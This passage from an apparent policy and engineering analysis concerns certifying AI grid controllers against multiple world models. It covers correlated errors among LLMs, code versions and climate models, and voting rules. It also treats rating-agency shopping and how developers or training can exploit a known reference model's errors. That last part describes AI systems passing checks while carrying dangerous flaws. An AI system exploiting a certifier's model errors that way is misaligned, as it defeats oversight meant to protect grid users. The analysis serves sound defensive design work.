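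Most of the shared failures came from one geometry error. The program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions used the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the tool or the language did little to prevent this. Of the 158 pairs of failing versions built with different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same cases.

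Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, and the mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. Most of that drop comes from outvoting the one very bad program, since the other 47 versions averaged about 173 failures. Voting could not remove the geometry error from groups in which two or more versions had it, and nearly a third of all groups still failed on some cases. None of the 11 admitted versions built with OpenAI's Codex failed. Voting among three therefore protects well against one bad supplier, but a certifier who could identify the best supplier would do better to use that one alone.

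A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. The researchers had 12 language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and combined the rest in groups of three or five. They then divided the gain in reliability from majority voting by the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. A score of 1 would mean that voting gave the full benefit expected from independent failures.

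| Programs in the vote | All groups | Groups with two or more AI models | Groups from one AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Five | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Single programs completely solved 88% of problems, compared with 90% for groups of three and 91% for groups of five. Changing the AI model made more difference than changing the programming language, and rewording the instructions made hardly any. The best pair of models solved 97% of problems, while the strongest model alone solved 98%.

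On ordinary tests, 66% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce, and this rose to 72% on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had mistakenly relied on the overall size of a grid of numbers instead of its layout. Programs that fail on different tests can therefore still share a misunderstanding.

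Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models of the time, and they chose problems that were neither very easy nor very hard for AI, so their exact percentages may not hold for other models or problems. Ron and colleagues found the same pattern in stronger models. If three providers use the same language model to write their world models, with a tool such as OpenWorld, a certifier may get much less protection than three independently built models would give.

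### Shared instructions

Separate teams can also make the same errors because they all received the same faulty specification. Bishop's review describes an experiment in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a protection program for a nuclear reactor. The programmers were experienced and quality control was good. Every remaining fault came from a gap or an ambiguity in the specification. Five of these faults appeared in only one version, because the teams had read the specification differently, and two appeared in two versions.

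In another reactor experiment, known as KFK, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults researchers found, but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. Ordinary testing seems better at catching programmers' slips than misleading requirements.

But a good specification does not prevent shared errors. Knight and Leveson used a specification they had cleaned up after an earlier experiment, and they attributed none of the shared faults to it. Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures in their study to weaknesses in the same specification, but their analysis only partly supports this. The specification was ambiguous about how to measure angles, which explains some failures, but the much more common circle error was a mistake in geometry.

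For world models, the equivalent of a specification is the brief that providers work from, which might list the variables to include, the weather to cover and the records to use. If the brief requires each power line's failure rate but omits storms that hit two lines at once, several providers may treat the failures as unrelated. Bishop points out that any number of versions can conform closely to the wrong specification. Giving each provider a differently worded brief could help, but he warns that different specifications may not be equivalent. The certifier would then struggle to tell a modelling error from a difference between the briefs.

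Making models easy to compare can also make them share errors. UCLA's researchers compared their programs' intermediate results during each run, so every program had to calculate the same quantities in a set order. Knight and Leveson argued that this made the designs practically identical. Providers who must all report line temperatures in the same three bands would have more design freedom than the UCLA programmers, but they might all miss a danger that depends on differences within a band.

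### No gold program for the world

In all these experiments, the researchers had correct answers to check against. Knight and Leveson had their gold program, and Nogueira and colleagues dropped six problems for allowing more than one valid answer. Nobody has a gold program for a power grid. If a storm is worse than any on record, engineers can only compare models with each other.

How well comparison works depends on how people handle disagreements. Bishop reports that when researchers rebuilt the three-country reactor experiment and investigated every disagreement, they found 31 of 33 faults. In two other experiments, comparison found only 18 of 27 and 123 of 270, partly because a fault counted as found only when a majority outvoted the faulty version. The review example assumed that comparison would expose nine in ten of the unshared defects that reviewers had missed. If it exposed only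 two in three, about 18% of unshared defects would survive with three models, against 7% of all defects with one. A single model would then do better even if the three had no defects in common. It would still do better if AI removed the effort of learning each model, with 5% of defects surviving against 12%. A certifier who pays for several models therefore also needs to pay for investigating their disagreements.

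Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. In the earlier example, 1% of cases are hard and a single model is wrong on about 0.51% of all cases. If the models give yes-or-no verdicts and two of them agree, the chance that both are wrong is about 0.25%, roughly half the risk with one model. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.0026%. On the hard cases, half of all agreements are wrong.

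Comparing only the final verdicts can also make unrelated errors coincide more often than they would by chance, an effect that Bishop calls error masking. Suppose two grid models each raise an alarm if any of several conditions holds, and the correct answer is "no alarm" in only 10% of stress tests. Each model has an unrelated error that wrongly signals one condition in 1% of tests. The error changes the verdict only when no other condition has raised the alarm, so each model gives a wrong verdict in 0.1% of tests. Both are wrong in 0.001%, ten times the rate expected if their wrong verdicts were independent. Comparing the conditions themselves, such as line temperatures, would reveal many of the hidden errors.

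Testing every model on the same records saves money but can leave the same errors in all of them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats this as a trade-off, because debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. A certifier could limit the problem by testing each provider's model on some storms not used to test the others, as Knight and Leveson did when they gave each program its own entry tests, but there may be too few severe storms on record to divide up.

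All models will share some errors because nobody knows better. If every possible team would overlook a certain hazard, t equals 1 for the cases where it matters, and ten models miss it as often as one does. Unlike a programmer who makes a geometry mistake, a modeller who overlooks a kind of grid failure that has never happened has no right answer to look up.

World models may have more independent errors than contest programs, although Nogueira and colleagues regard contest problems as a best case for independence because each has a clear specification and one correct behaviour. The programmers in these experiments all worked from one document, whereas providers of world models can collect their own evidence. One might install sensors on power lines while another runs laboratory tests on transformers, and each could then get right some cases that the other finds hard. World models also predict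 quantities, so their errors have a direction. In the reactor experiment, some faults never caused a joint failure because one program could be wrong only by answering 1 and the other only by answering 0. A grid model that tends to overstate the risk of a blackout would similarly expose some errors in one that tends to understate it.

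## How to measure the independence of existing models

Knight and Leveson could compare 27 versions of one program, but a certifier will have only the few world models that providers offer and needs to know how much a second or third would add. Researchers have studied the same question for language models and climate models. Many convert the correlation between models' errors into an effective number of models, the number of fully independent models that would be equally informative.

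### From a correlation to an effective number

Suppose N world models each predict the temperature of a power line, and the certifier averages their predictions. Each model's error is zero on average and has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation r. The variance of the average adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, then divides by N²:

Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] / N² = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)r] / N

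Averaging n independent models would give a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The N models count as N independent models when r = 0 and as one when r = 1. For any positive r, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, because averaging removes only the part of the error that the models do not share.

| Error correlation | Three models are worth | Ten models are worth | Upper limit for any number |
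|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.21 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.42 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.59 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If each model's temperature prediction is typically off by 10 °C, averaging three independent models reduces the error to 5.8 °C. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging only reduces it to 9.2 °C.

The formula assumes that the models are equally good, and it leaves out any constant error. If three models all understate the temperature by about 8 °C but their remaining errors are unrelated, r is zero and the effective number of models is three, yet their average is still about 8 °C too low. A certifier should therefore report the models' average error alongside the correlation.

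### Measurements on AI models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 language models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and 71 models on a second set of 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer an average of 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Picking wrong answers at random would give 13% and 33%. Models from the same developer agreed on more of their errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

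These percentages cannot go into the formula because they do not show how often two models are wrong together. Two models could rarely fail on the same question but choose the same wrong answer whenever they did. Kim and colleagues measured a correlation in a third test, where 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences from human ratings correlated at about 0.65.

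Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a higher figure for forecasts. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three companies, for the probability of each of 568 events that had already been decided. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

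Part of that correlation is luck. If an event has a true probability of 30% and all three models correctly forecast 30%, they all have the same large error when it happens. In Spiro's data, the models' average squared error was about 0.175, compared with 0.084 for the human forecasters on Metaculus, the website that supplied the questions. Even if the humans' error was entirely luck, luck would produce a correlation of only roughly 0.5 between the models. The models therefore seem to share real errors too, although some of these may come from news that the humans had read and the models had not.

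Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges that choose the better of two answers, counting each wrong choice as an error. On 400 pairs of answers from the RewardBench test, frontier judges (the most capable commercial models) from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42. For three of Google's Gemini models, it was 0.40, so changing provider made little difference. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

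The errors of a frontier judge and a small model with downloadable weights had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five such models to six frontier judges raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the frontier judges. When error rates differ that much, the correlation can't exceed about 0.49, even if the weaker judge is wrong every time the stronger one is. At 0.07, the weaker judge would still be wrong on about 43% of the stronger judge's errors. A majority vote of all eleven models was right on 91.5% of pairs, while GPT, Claude and Grok voting alone reached 93.3%. A low correlation is therefore a poor reason to add a weak model, although the larger group did better on a second test where the frontier judges were much less accurate.

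Other tasks give similar results:

- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured numerical estimates, which are closer to what a world model produces. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 models were worth 1.65. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.
- In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classifying software were worth about 1.6.
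- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of them.

The work closest to formal world models is *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), in which AI models translated programming tasks into formal specifications. When two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in exactly the same way 25% of the time if they used the same formal language and 22% if they used different ones. On a second set of tasks, the rates were 10% and 6%. These rates again count only identical errors, but two world models can both miss a blackout because of different errors.

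Different kinds of AI models may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares language models that reason before answering with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities. When the language models judged the cases on which Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of their verdicts repeated its error, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent.

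Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Suppose two judges make unrelated mistakes on 5% of yes-or-no questions, and 3% of the official answers are wrong. Both judges will usually appear to be wrong on that 3%, which gives a measured correlation of about 0.33 instead of zero. Mistakes in the key account for a larger share of the apparent errors of accurate models, so they may explain part of the link between accuracy and correlation. Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of the reference answers and the correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23, but they tested small models that were wrong more than a third of the time.

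### When every model is wrong

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three grid models each give the wrong verdict on 10 of 100 storms, and each pair is wrong together on 4. In one case, all three models are wrong on the same four storms. In another, each pair is wrong on a different four storms, so at least one model is always right. In both cases, the correlation between each pair is 0.33 and the effective number of independent models is 1.8.

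Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that this problem arises for any group of three or more models. He also found that all 67 models in a large group were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

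The question format also affects how often models fail together. For each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of Chen's models was right. When he asked the same questions without the answer options, there were ten that every model got wrong. A world model has no list of options to choose from, so multiple-choice tests probably underestimate how often world models would fail together.

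The effective number can rise while decisions get worse. Hossain and colleagues changed the reference answers so that a group of judges with the same weakness would often be wrong together. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, although the majority's decisions became less reliable.

The most useful figure for certification would be how often several accurate world models all understate the danger of the same action, but none of these studies measured it. A frontier pair's correlation of 0.42 is a better guide than 0.07, because a certifier would probably reject a model as inaccurate as the small judges. The 0.59 for numerical estimates measures something closer to what certification needs, but it comes from small language models working without the sensors, physical equations and operating records that a provider could use.

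### Climate models

Climate modelling offers evidence about existing world models. Institutes in many countries build their own climate models and run the same experiments for an international project called CMIP, so researchers can compare the results with each other and with observations.

In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) mapped the errors that 24 models made in simulating the climate of 1979–1999. They did this for 35 quantities, including rainfall, wind and cloud cover, and measured how similar the models' error maps were. They estimated that the 24 models were equivalent to between 7.5 and 9 independent models, after removing the error pattern that all the models had in common. When they left that pattern in, one of their two methods gave only three to four. A certifier should leave it in, because comparing models can't reveal an error that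 they all share.

Even three to four may be too high, because that method counts distinct patterns of error, which gives a higher number than the formula for averages. If all pairs of models were equally correlated, three to four patterns would imply a correlation of about 0.5. By the formula, the 24 models would then be equivalent to about two independent models.

Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, doubt that such counts are clearly justified. Their example is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which ranged from 2.1 to 4.4 °C in the models that Pennell and Reichler studied. If eight independent models were each equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all eight erred on the same side would be 1 in 128. Scientists could then be 99% sure that the true value lay within the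 range, which Annan and Hargreaves consider unrealistic given the limitations that all climate models share. An effective number therefore applies only to the quantity and the kind of error that the researchers measured.

Shared code explains some of the similarity between climate models. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped models by their simulated temperature and rainfall. Models from the same institution, models with versions of the same atmospheric component, and successive versions of one model were grouped closely together. *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (Kuma et al., 2023) traced the models' code and identified 12 main families. The three largest accounted for about 70% of the models in CMIP's sixth round, up from 52% in the fifth, according to a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024).

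Shared code is an unreliable guide to how alike two models are. The two largest climate model families contain models with widely differing climate sensitivities, partly because each institute adjusts the shared components in its own way. When Pennell and Reichler removed six models that had a close relative in the set, the effective number of models rose by less than 10%. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that separate research groups also share literature, ideas about how to represent physical processes, and data for evaluating their models.

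Ignoring these links can change a forecast. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) used 13 selected models to estimate a 72% chance that warming would pass 2 °C under a moderate emissions scenario. The estimate rose to 85% when all 24 available models were used. Several of the added models were variants of ones already included, so some of the same assumptions were counted more than once.

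One remedy is to count each family of models only once. Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread*, sorted 37 models with different names into 19 groups. Counting each group once lowered the median climate sensitivity by 0.43 °C. Two accurate models resemble each other even if they are independent, because both resemble the real climate. The researchers therefore compared features that modellers rarely adjust to match observations, such as the absolute temperature of the globe, and checked the groups against the models' documentation.

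Grid models may be more independent than climate models, because climate scientists all observe the same planet while grid providers can gather separate evidence. The grid models would lose some of this advantage if providers used the same few language models to write them.

### A procedure for certifiers

A certifier could measure the independence of its world models in four steps.

1. Record what the models share. Each provider lists its data, any AI models it used, the code it borrowed, the staff who made the main modelling choices, and its physical assumptions. The list shows where to look for shared errors, but it may be incomplete. Kim and colleagues found one model from Google and one from a company called Writer that gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both missed, and they knew of no public link between the two. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated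 Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a check that could expose such links. It compares how often a pair gives the same wrong answer with how often the other models do, which allows for wrong answers that tempt everyone.

2. Test every model on the same cases with known outcomes. For a power grid, these could be past storms, equipment failures and planned outages that no provider used to build its model. The certifier should choose cases by their physical severity. If it picked cases on which the models disagree, it would leave out every case on which they are all wrong in the same way. It should also check the records carefully, because a faulty sensor can make several correct models appear to share an error. Providers should not see these cases until the certifier has replaced them, or they may correct their models for those storms alone.

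3. Count joint failures on the hard cases. A failure here means that the model approves a command that proved dangerous. The certifier reports how often each model fails, how often each pair fails, and how often all of them fail. It can add the average error and the effective number for quantities such as line temperature, but those figures should not replace the count.

4. State the uncertainty, and repeat the test whenever a provider makes a major change to its model.

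Suppose a certifier tests three grid models on 200 hard cases. Each model approves a dangerous command in 20 cases, and in 6 cases all three approve it. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.2. The estimated rate of joint failure on hard cases is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1% to 6.4%.

That interval treats the 200 cases as unrelated. If they come from only 25 storms, one unusual storm could account for all six joint failures, and the real uncertainty is larger. The certifier can estimate this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing 25 storms at random from the 25, allowing repeats, and recalculating the rate each time.

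Even if all three models never fail on the same case, the rate of joint failure may not be zero. After 200 unrelated cases without a joint failure, the certifier can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 1.5%. To show that it is below one in 1,000, the certifier would need about 3,000 hard cases without a joint failure, and few grids will have records of that many severe storms. Laboratory tests and planned outages could supply some of the missing cases, but simulated storms could not, because their outcomes would come from another model.

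## How verdicts are combined and who chooses the provider

Having several world models can make certification safer or more dangerous than having one, depending on the acceptance rule. Suppose each of three grid models passes 5% of unsafe AI systems, and their errors are independent. If all three must pass a system, an unsafe one gets through with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. If one pass is enough, an unsafe system is stopped only when all three models fail it, so it gets through with probability 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, nearly three times the rate with a single model.

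| Acceptance rule | Unsafe approved, independent errors | Safe refused, independent errors | Unsafe approved, half of errors shared | Safe refused, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 5% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| All three must pass | 0.0125% | 27.1% | 2.5% | 19.2% |
| Majority | 0.7% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Any one is enough | 14.3% | 0.1% | 9.8% | 5.0% |

In the last two columns, half of each model's errors fall on systems that all three get wrong, and the rest are independent. Under "all must pass", unsafe systems then pass 200 times as often as they would if all errors were independent. The "any one" rule becomes less dangerous, because the second and third models add fewer mistaken passes to those of the first.

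Part of the benefit of "all must pass" comes from its strictness, which a certifier could also get from one model by lowering the risk limit. If the model's errors behave like normally distributed noise, a limit low enough to refuse 27.1% of safe systems would let through about 1% of unsafe ones. Three independent models let through about one-eightieth as many unsafe systems while refusing the same share of safe ones.

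"All must pass" also becomes stricter as more providers join. With ten independent models, it would refuse 65% of safe systems. A single provider that is careless or has ties to a developer's competitor could block every approval. A certifier with more than a few models would probably need a majority rule or some way to overrule an outlier.

### Provider shopping

If a developer may choose among approved providers after seeing their results, one favorable verdict is enough for acceptance, whatever the certifier's stated rule. This is provider shopping, and it can mislead the certifier even if every provider is honest.

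Suppose three providers each estimate the logarithm of the risk. Each provider is right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. The lowest of the three estimates is then 0.85s too low on average. With ten providers, the lowest is 1.54s too low on average.

Now let the errors have correlation r. Each error then has a common part, with variance rs², and a separate part, with variance (1 − r)s². The common part raises or lowers all three estimates equally, so it gives the developer nothing to choose between. Only the separate parts matter, and their standard deviation is s√(1 − r), so:

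Average understatement by the lowest of three = 0.85 × s × √(1 − r)

The highest estimate is too high by the same amount, which is the margin of caution that "all must pass" provides. Shared errors therefore reduce both this protection and the advantage of shopping for a lenient provider.

For example, suppose s corresponds to a factor of two, so that about two-thirds of estimates fall between half and double the true risk. If the true risk of a major blackout is 1 in 1,000 per year, the lowest of three independent estimates is typically about 1 in 1,800. If the estimates instead have the correlation of 0.59 measured for small language models' numerical estimates, the lowest is typically about 1 in 1,460.

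The effect on approvals can be larger. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and a controller's true risk is 1 in 500. One provider would pass it 16% of the time. A developer who can pick the best of three independent results would get a pass 40% of the time, or 82% of the time with ten results.

### What happened with credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to default. The borrower usually pays for the rating, and a mistake may take years to show. World model providers paid by developers would be in a similar position, since a model can look accurate until an unusual storm exposes its errors.

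A 2009 theory by the economists Skreta and Veldkamp predicts that issuers shop more for ratings of complex assets, because agencies disagree more about them, according to *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?*, a research review by Bae, Driss and Roberts (2017). In the calculation above, complexity would make s larger. Results from different world models of a national grid would probably differ a good deal.

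*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) adds agencies that can inflate their ratings but risk their reputation if the investment fails. In its model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and each agency gets an imperfect signal of which it is. The issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to buy and publish it, and some investors take published ratings at face value. If the signals are 80% accurate and the agencies are honest, a bad investment has a 20% chance of getting a good rating from a single agency and a 36% chance of getting at least one good rating from two agencies.

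Bolton and colleagues found that the market works less well with two agencies than with one under a broad range of conditions, and under all conditions when reputations develop over two periods. The result depends on shopping for ratings and on investors being trusting, so it would not apply to a certifier who insists on seeing every provider's estimate.

The best-known evidence on real ratings comes from the growth of Fitch, a third large agency in a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) had dominated. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded between 1995 and 2006.

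Ratings from the older agencies were higher where Fitch had a larger share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a rise equivalent to moving one company in five up one step, such as from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time, the figure fell to about one in nine.

The ratings also became less informative. Companies rated below "investment grade", the line between safer and riskier borrowers, should default much more often than those rated above it. In one calculation, they were 7.7 times as likely as the others to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

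Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, and so gave it less reason to protect that reputation. Shopping is an unlikely explanation because Moody's and S&P rated essentially all taxable corporate bonds publicly issued in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid, so a company could not suppress a harsh rating.

Fitch's growth also led the Lehman bond index to change its acceptance rule. Until July 2005, the index classified a bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P ratings. After that, it used the middle of the Moody's, S&P and Fitch ratings. In the earlier example, the equivalent change would be from requiring both of two models to pass a system, which approves 0.25% of unsafe systems, to requiring two of three, which approves 0.7%. A Fitch rating could now make a bond investment grade when only one of the older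 agencies had rated it that highly, but it could not exclude a bond that both had rated investment grade.

Issuers seem to have benefited from such rescues. In a study by Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, which Bae, Driss and Roberts summarise, a Fitch rating lowered a company's borrowing costs only when it broke a tie between Moody's and S&P over whether the debt was investment grade. When Fitch took the favourable side, the interest rate fell by about 0.4 percentage points.

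Other researchers dispute that competition raised corporate ratings at all. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure, Fitch's market share, and found no relation once they allowed for unobserved features of each industry that could affect both. Findings from other markets are mixed too:

- When S&P began rating insurers, which only one agency had covered before, it set a higher standard than the incumbent, according to a study by Doherty and colleagues that Bae, Driss and Roberts describe.
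- For government debt in 2000–2016, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that ratings from S&P and Moody's rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after a smaller agency, DBRS, did.

The evidence of harm is stronger for complex products. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools many loans or bonds and sells claims on them in slices, the safest of which receive the top rating, AAA. The size of the AAA slice depends heavily on an agency's model of how likely the loans are to default and how often they default together. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, obtained the detailed assumptions of both Moody's and S&P for 716 CDOs.

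On the same CDO, the two agencies' default probabilities differed by an average of 30% and their default correlations by 57%. These differences would have changed the size of the AAA slice by about 10%. Yet of the slices that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96% by value received AAA from both.

Adjustments made outside the models explain part of this agreement. When Moody's assumptions supported an AAA slice 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P typically added 7% to its own model's result. In the opposite case, Moody's added 3.5%. Griffin and colleagues call this catering, or relaxing standards to match a more lenient rival. They also found that larger adjustments predicted later downgrades, which suggests that the adjustments did not reflect good information missing from the models.

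A second rating gave investors little protection. Investors accepted lower returns on AAA slices with two ratings, but these slices defaulted more often than those rated by only one agency. In *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), however, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that in a wider group of securities, those with one rating were more likely to be downgraded. Their data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. More than 80% of the slices they studied had two or three ratings. They partly blame the downgrades on statistical models that did not allow for a bad economy causing many defaults at once.

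The problem may be recurring with private ratings, which only the issuer and a limited group of investors can see. US life insurers use these ratings to determine how much capital they must hold. The three largest agencies rated roughly 1,000 private securities in 2023, while smaller specialised firms rated about 7,000, according to Institutional Investor. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) estimates that bonds with private ratings carry extra risk equivalent to three rating steps. It attributes a substantial part of this to the bonds being hard to sell, not to a higher chance of default.

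A Columbia Business School study found that privately rated bonds suffered more credit losses than public bonds with the same rating. Rosanes reports in *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper* that the researchers estimated insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital. KBRA, a rating agency with a commercial interest in the question, replied in *Private Credit* that the study supports a narrower and more modest conclusion than its title and abstract suggest.

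The CDO evidence is probably more relevant to world models than the evidence on corporate bonds, because outsiders could not easily check a complex grid model as they can a company's published accounts, and because a few large developers might account for most of a provider's income. Formal certificates remove one opportunity for catering. Each certificate refers to a particular version of a model, so a provider could not quietly add 7% to the result, though it could still choose lenient assumptions when building the model.

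### Who pays

Who pays a rating agency seems to affect its ratings. S&P charged investors for corporate bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging issuers, as Moody's already did. In a review, Bae, Driss and Roberts summarise a study by Jiang and colleagues, who found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the change and similar afterwards. S&P's ratings rose more for issuers that brought it more business. The review also describes Xia's finding that S&P's ratings became stricter and more informative after Egan-Jones, which investors pay, began rating the same companies. Competition from a provider that developers do not pay might therefore improve world models.

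In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main credit rating agencies under which issuers would pay before knowing their rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, paying upfront removes the agencies' incentive to inflate ratings but does not stop issuers from hiding bad ones. They therefore recommend automatically disclosing every rating an issuer requests. They also warn that an agency with a guaranteed fee has less reason to invest in accuracy, so someone has to oversee its methods.

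A certifier could apply all three measures by charging developers a fixed fee, paying the providers itself, and requiring them to register every run before it starts. It would also have to give every approved provider access to the AI system. Moody's and S&P could rate corporate bonds without the issuer's cooperation because companies publish their accounts, but issuers of CDOs could avoid an unwelcome rating by withholding information.

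### Designing for one known model

A single reference model ends provider shopping, but it also lets every developer test many versions of a controller against the same fixed model and submit the one with the lowest predicted risk. Suppose 1,000 versions are equally risky in reality, and the model's errors vary from version to version with standard deviation s. The submitted version's predicted risk is then 3.2s too low on average, nearly four times the 0.85s from shopping among three providers. If s corresponds to a factor of two, the certificate typically understates the risk by a factor of 9.5.

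In practice some versions are safer than others, so the search also finds real improvements. If the true risks vary as much as the model's errors do, the chosen version typically looks 24 times as safe as the average one but is really about five times as safe, so the certificate understates its risk by a factor of about five. Once developers have found most of the real improvements, further searching mainly finds versions whose risk the model underestimates.

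This can happen without anyone trying to cheat, because training an AI system inside the reference model is also a search, usually over far more than 1,000 variations. If the model exaggerates how much wind cools a power line, training will favour controllers that overload lines on windy days. Forty operators could end up with controllers that share this dangerous flaw if their developers all train in that model.

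Nobody seems to have measured this effect for AI systems certified against a world model. The closest evidence again comes from CDOs. Griffin and colleagues found signs that the banks designing them targeted Moody's model more often than S&P's. The agencies published their criteria, so the banks could adjust a CDO until it just reached the rating they wanted.

### Assignment, held-back models and worst-case rules

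A certifier could respond in at least three ways. It could assign one of several known models at random, base its decision on the highest risk estimate from any of them, or test the finished system in a model the developer has never seen. The table shows how far the estimate behind the decision would typically understate the risk in each case. It assumes 1,000 equally risky versions of the system, models with errors of about a factor of two, and a developer who picks the version most likely to do well under the arrangement.

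| Arrangement | Understatement with independent errors | Understatement with error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One known reference model | 9.5 times | 9.5 times |
| Three known models, one assigned at random after submission | 3.7 times | 6.3 times |
| Three known models, highest estimate decides | 2.6 times | 4.7 times |
| One known model for design, one held-back model for the decision | None | 3.1 times |

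Random assignment needs the fewest certifying runs of the three remedies, with only one per system. It prevents shopping completely, but it limits design for a known model only if the certifier assigns the model after the developer submits the system. A developer who learns the assignment earlier can design for that model, and the understatement returns to 9.5 times. The US Securities and Exchange Commission studied assigned credit ratings in a December 2012 report. Griffin and colleagues noted a few months later that some observers expected little reform to follow.

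Under a worst-case rule, a developer gains only from behaviour whose risk every model underestimates, which is harder to find. The rule is the same as "all must pass", so it also refuses more safe systems than the other rules do. It suits decisions where a wrong approval would be much worse than a wrong refusal.

A held-back model gives the best protection in the table because the search cannot favour errors that only this model makes, but it still shares some errors with the known model. If the search lowers the known model's estimate by some amount on the log scale, the held-back model's estimate falls on average by r times that amount. A held-back variant from the same provider would therefore help much less than a model from a different team with different data.

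Each use of a held-back model reveals something about it. If the model passes 5% of unsafe systems, and each revised version of a refused system has an independent 5% chance of passing, a developer is more likely than not to get an unsafe system past it within 14 attempts. The certifier could limit resubmissions, test many developers' systems in one batch, and then replace the model, but someone must validate each replacement.

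But secrecy also prevents outside experts from looking for mistakes in the model and developers from checking whether a refusal was justified. Arguments over disclosing the Federal Reserve's stress-test models involve the same trade-off. One compromise is to publish a digital fingerprint of the model before the decision and the model itself afterward. Anyone could then confirm that the certifier had not changed the model, and the developer could challenge the result.

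These arrangements can also be combined. Developers could design with a public reference model, and the certifier could apply a worst-case rule to the verdicts from that model and a held-back one. Most of the engineering would still benefit from a common model, but the final decision would not depend on it alone.

### Investigating disagreements

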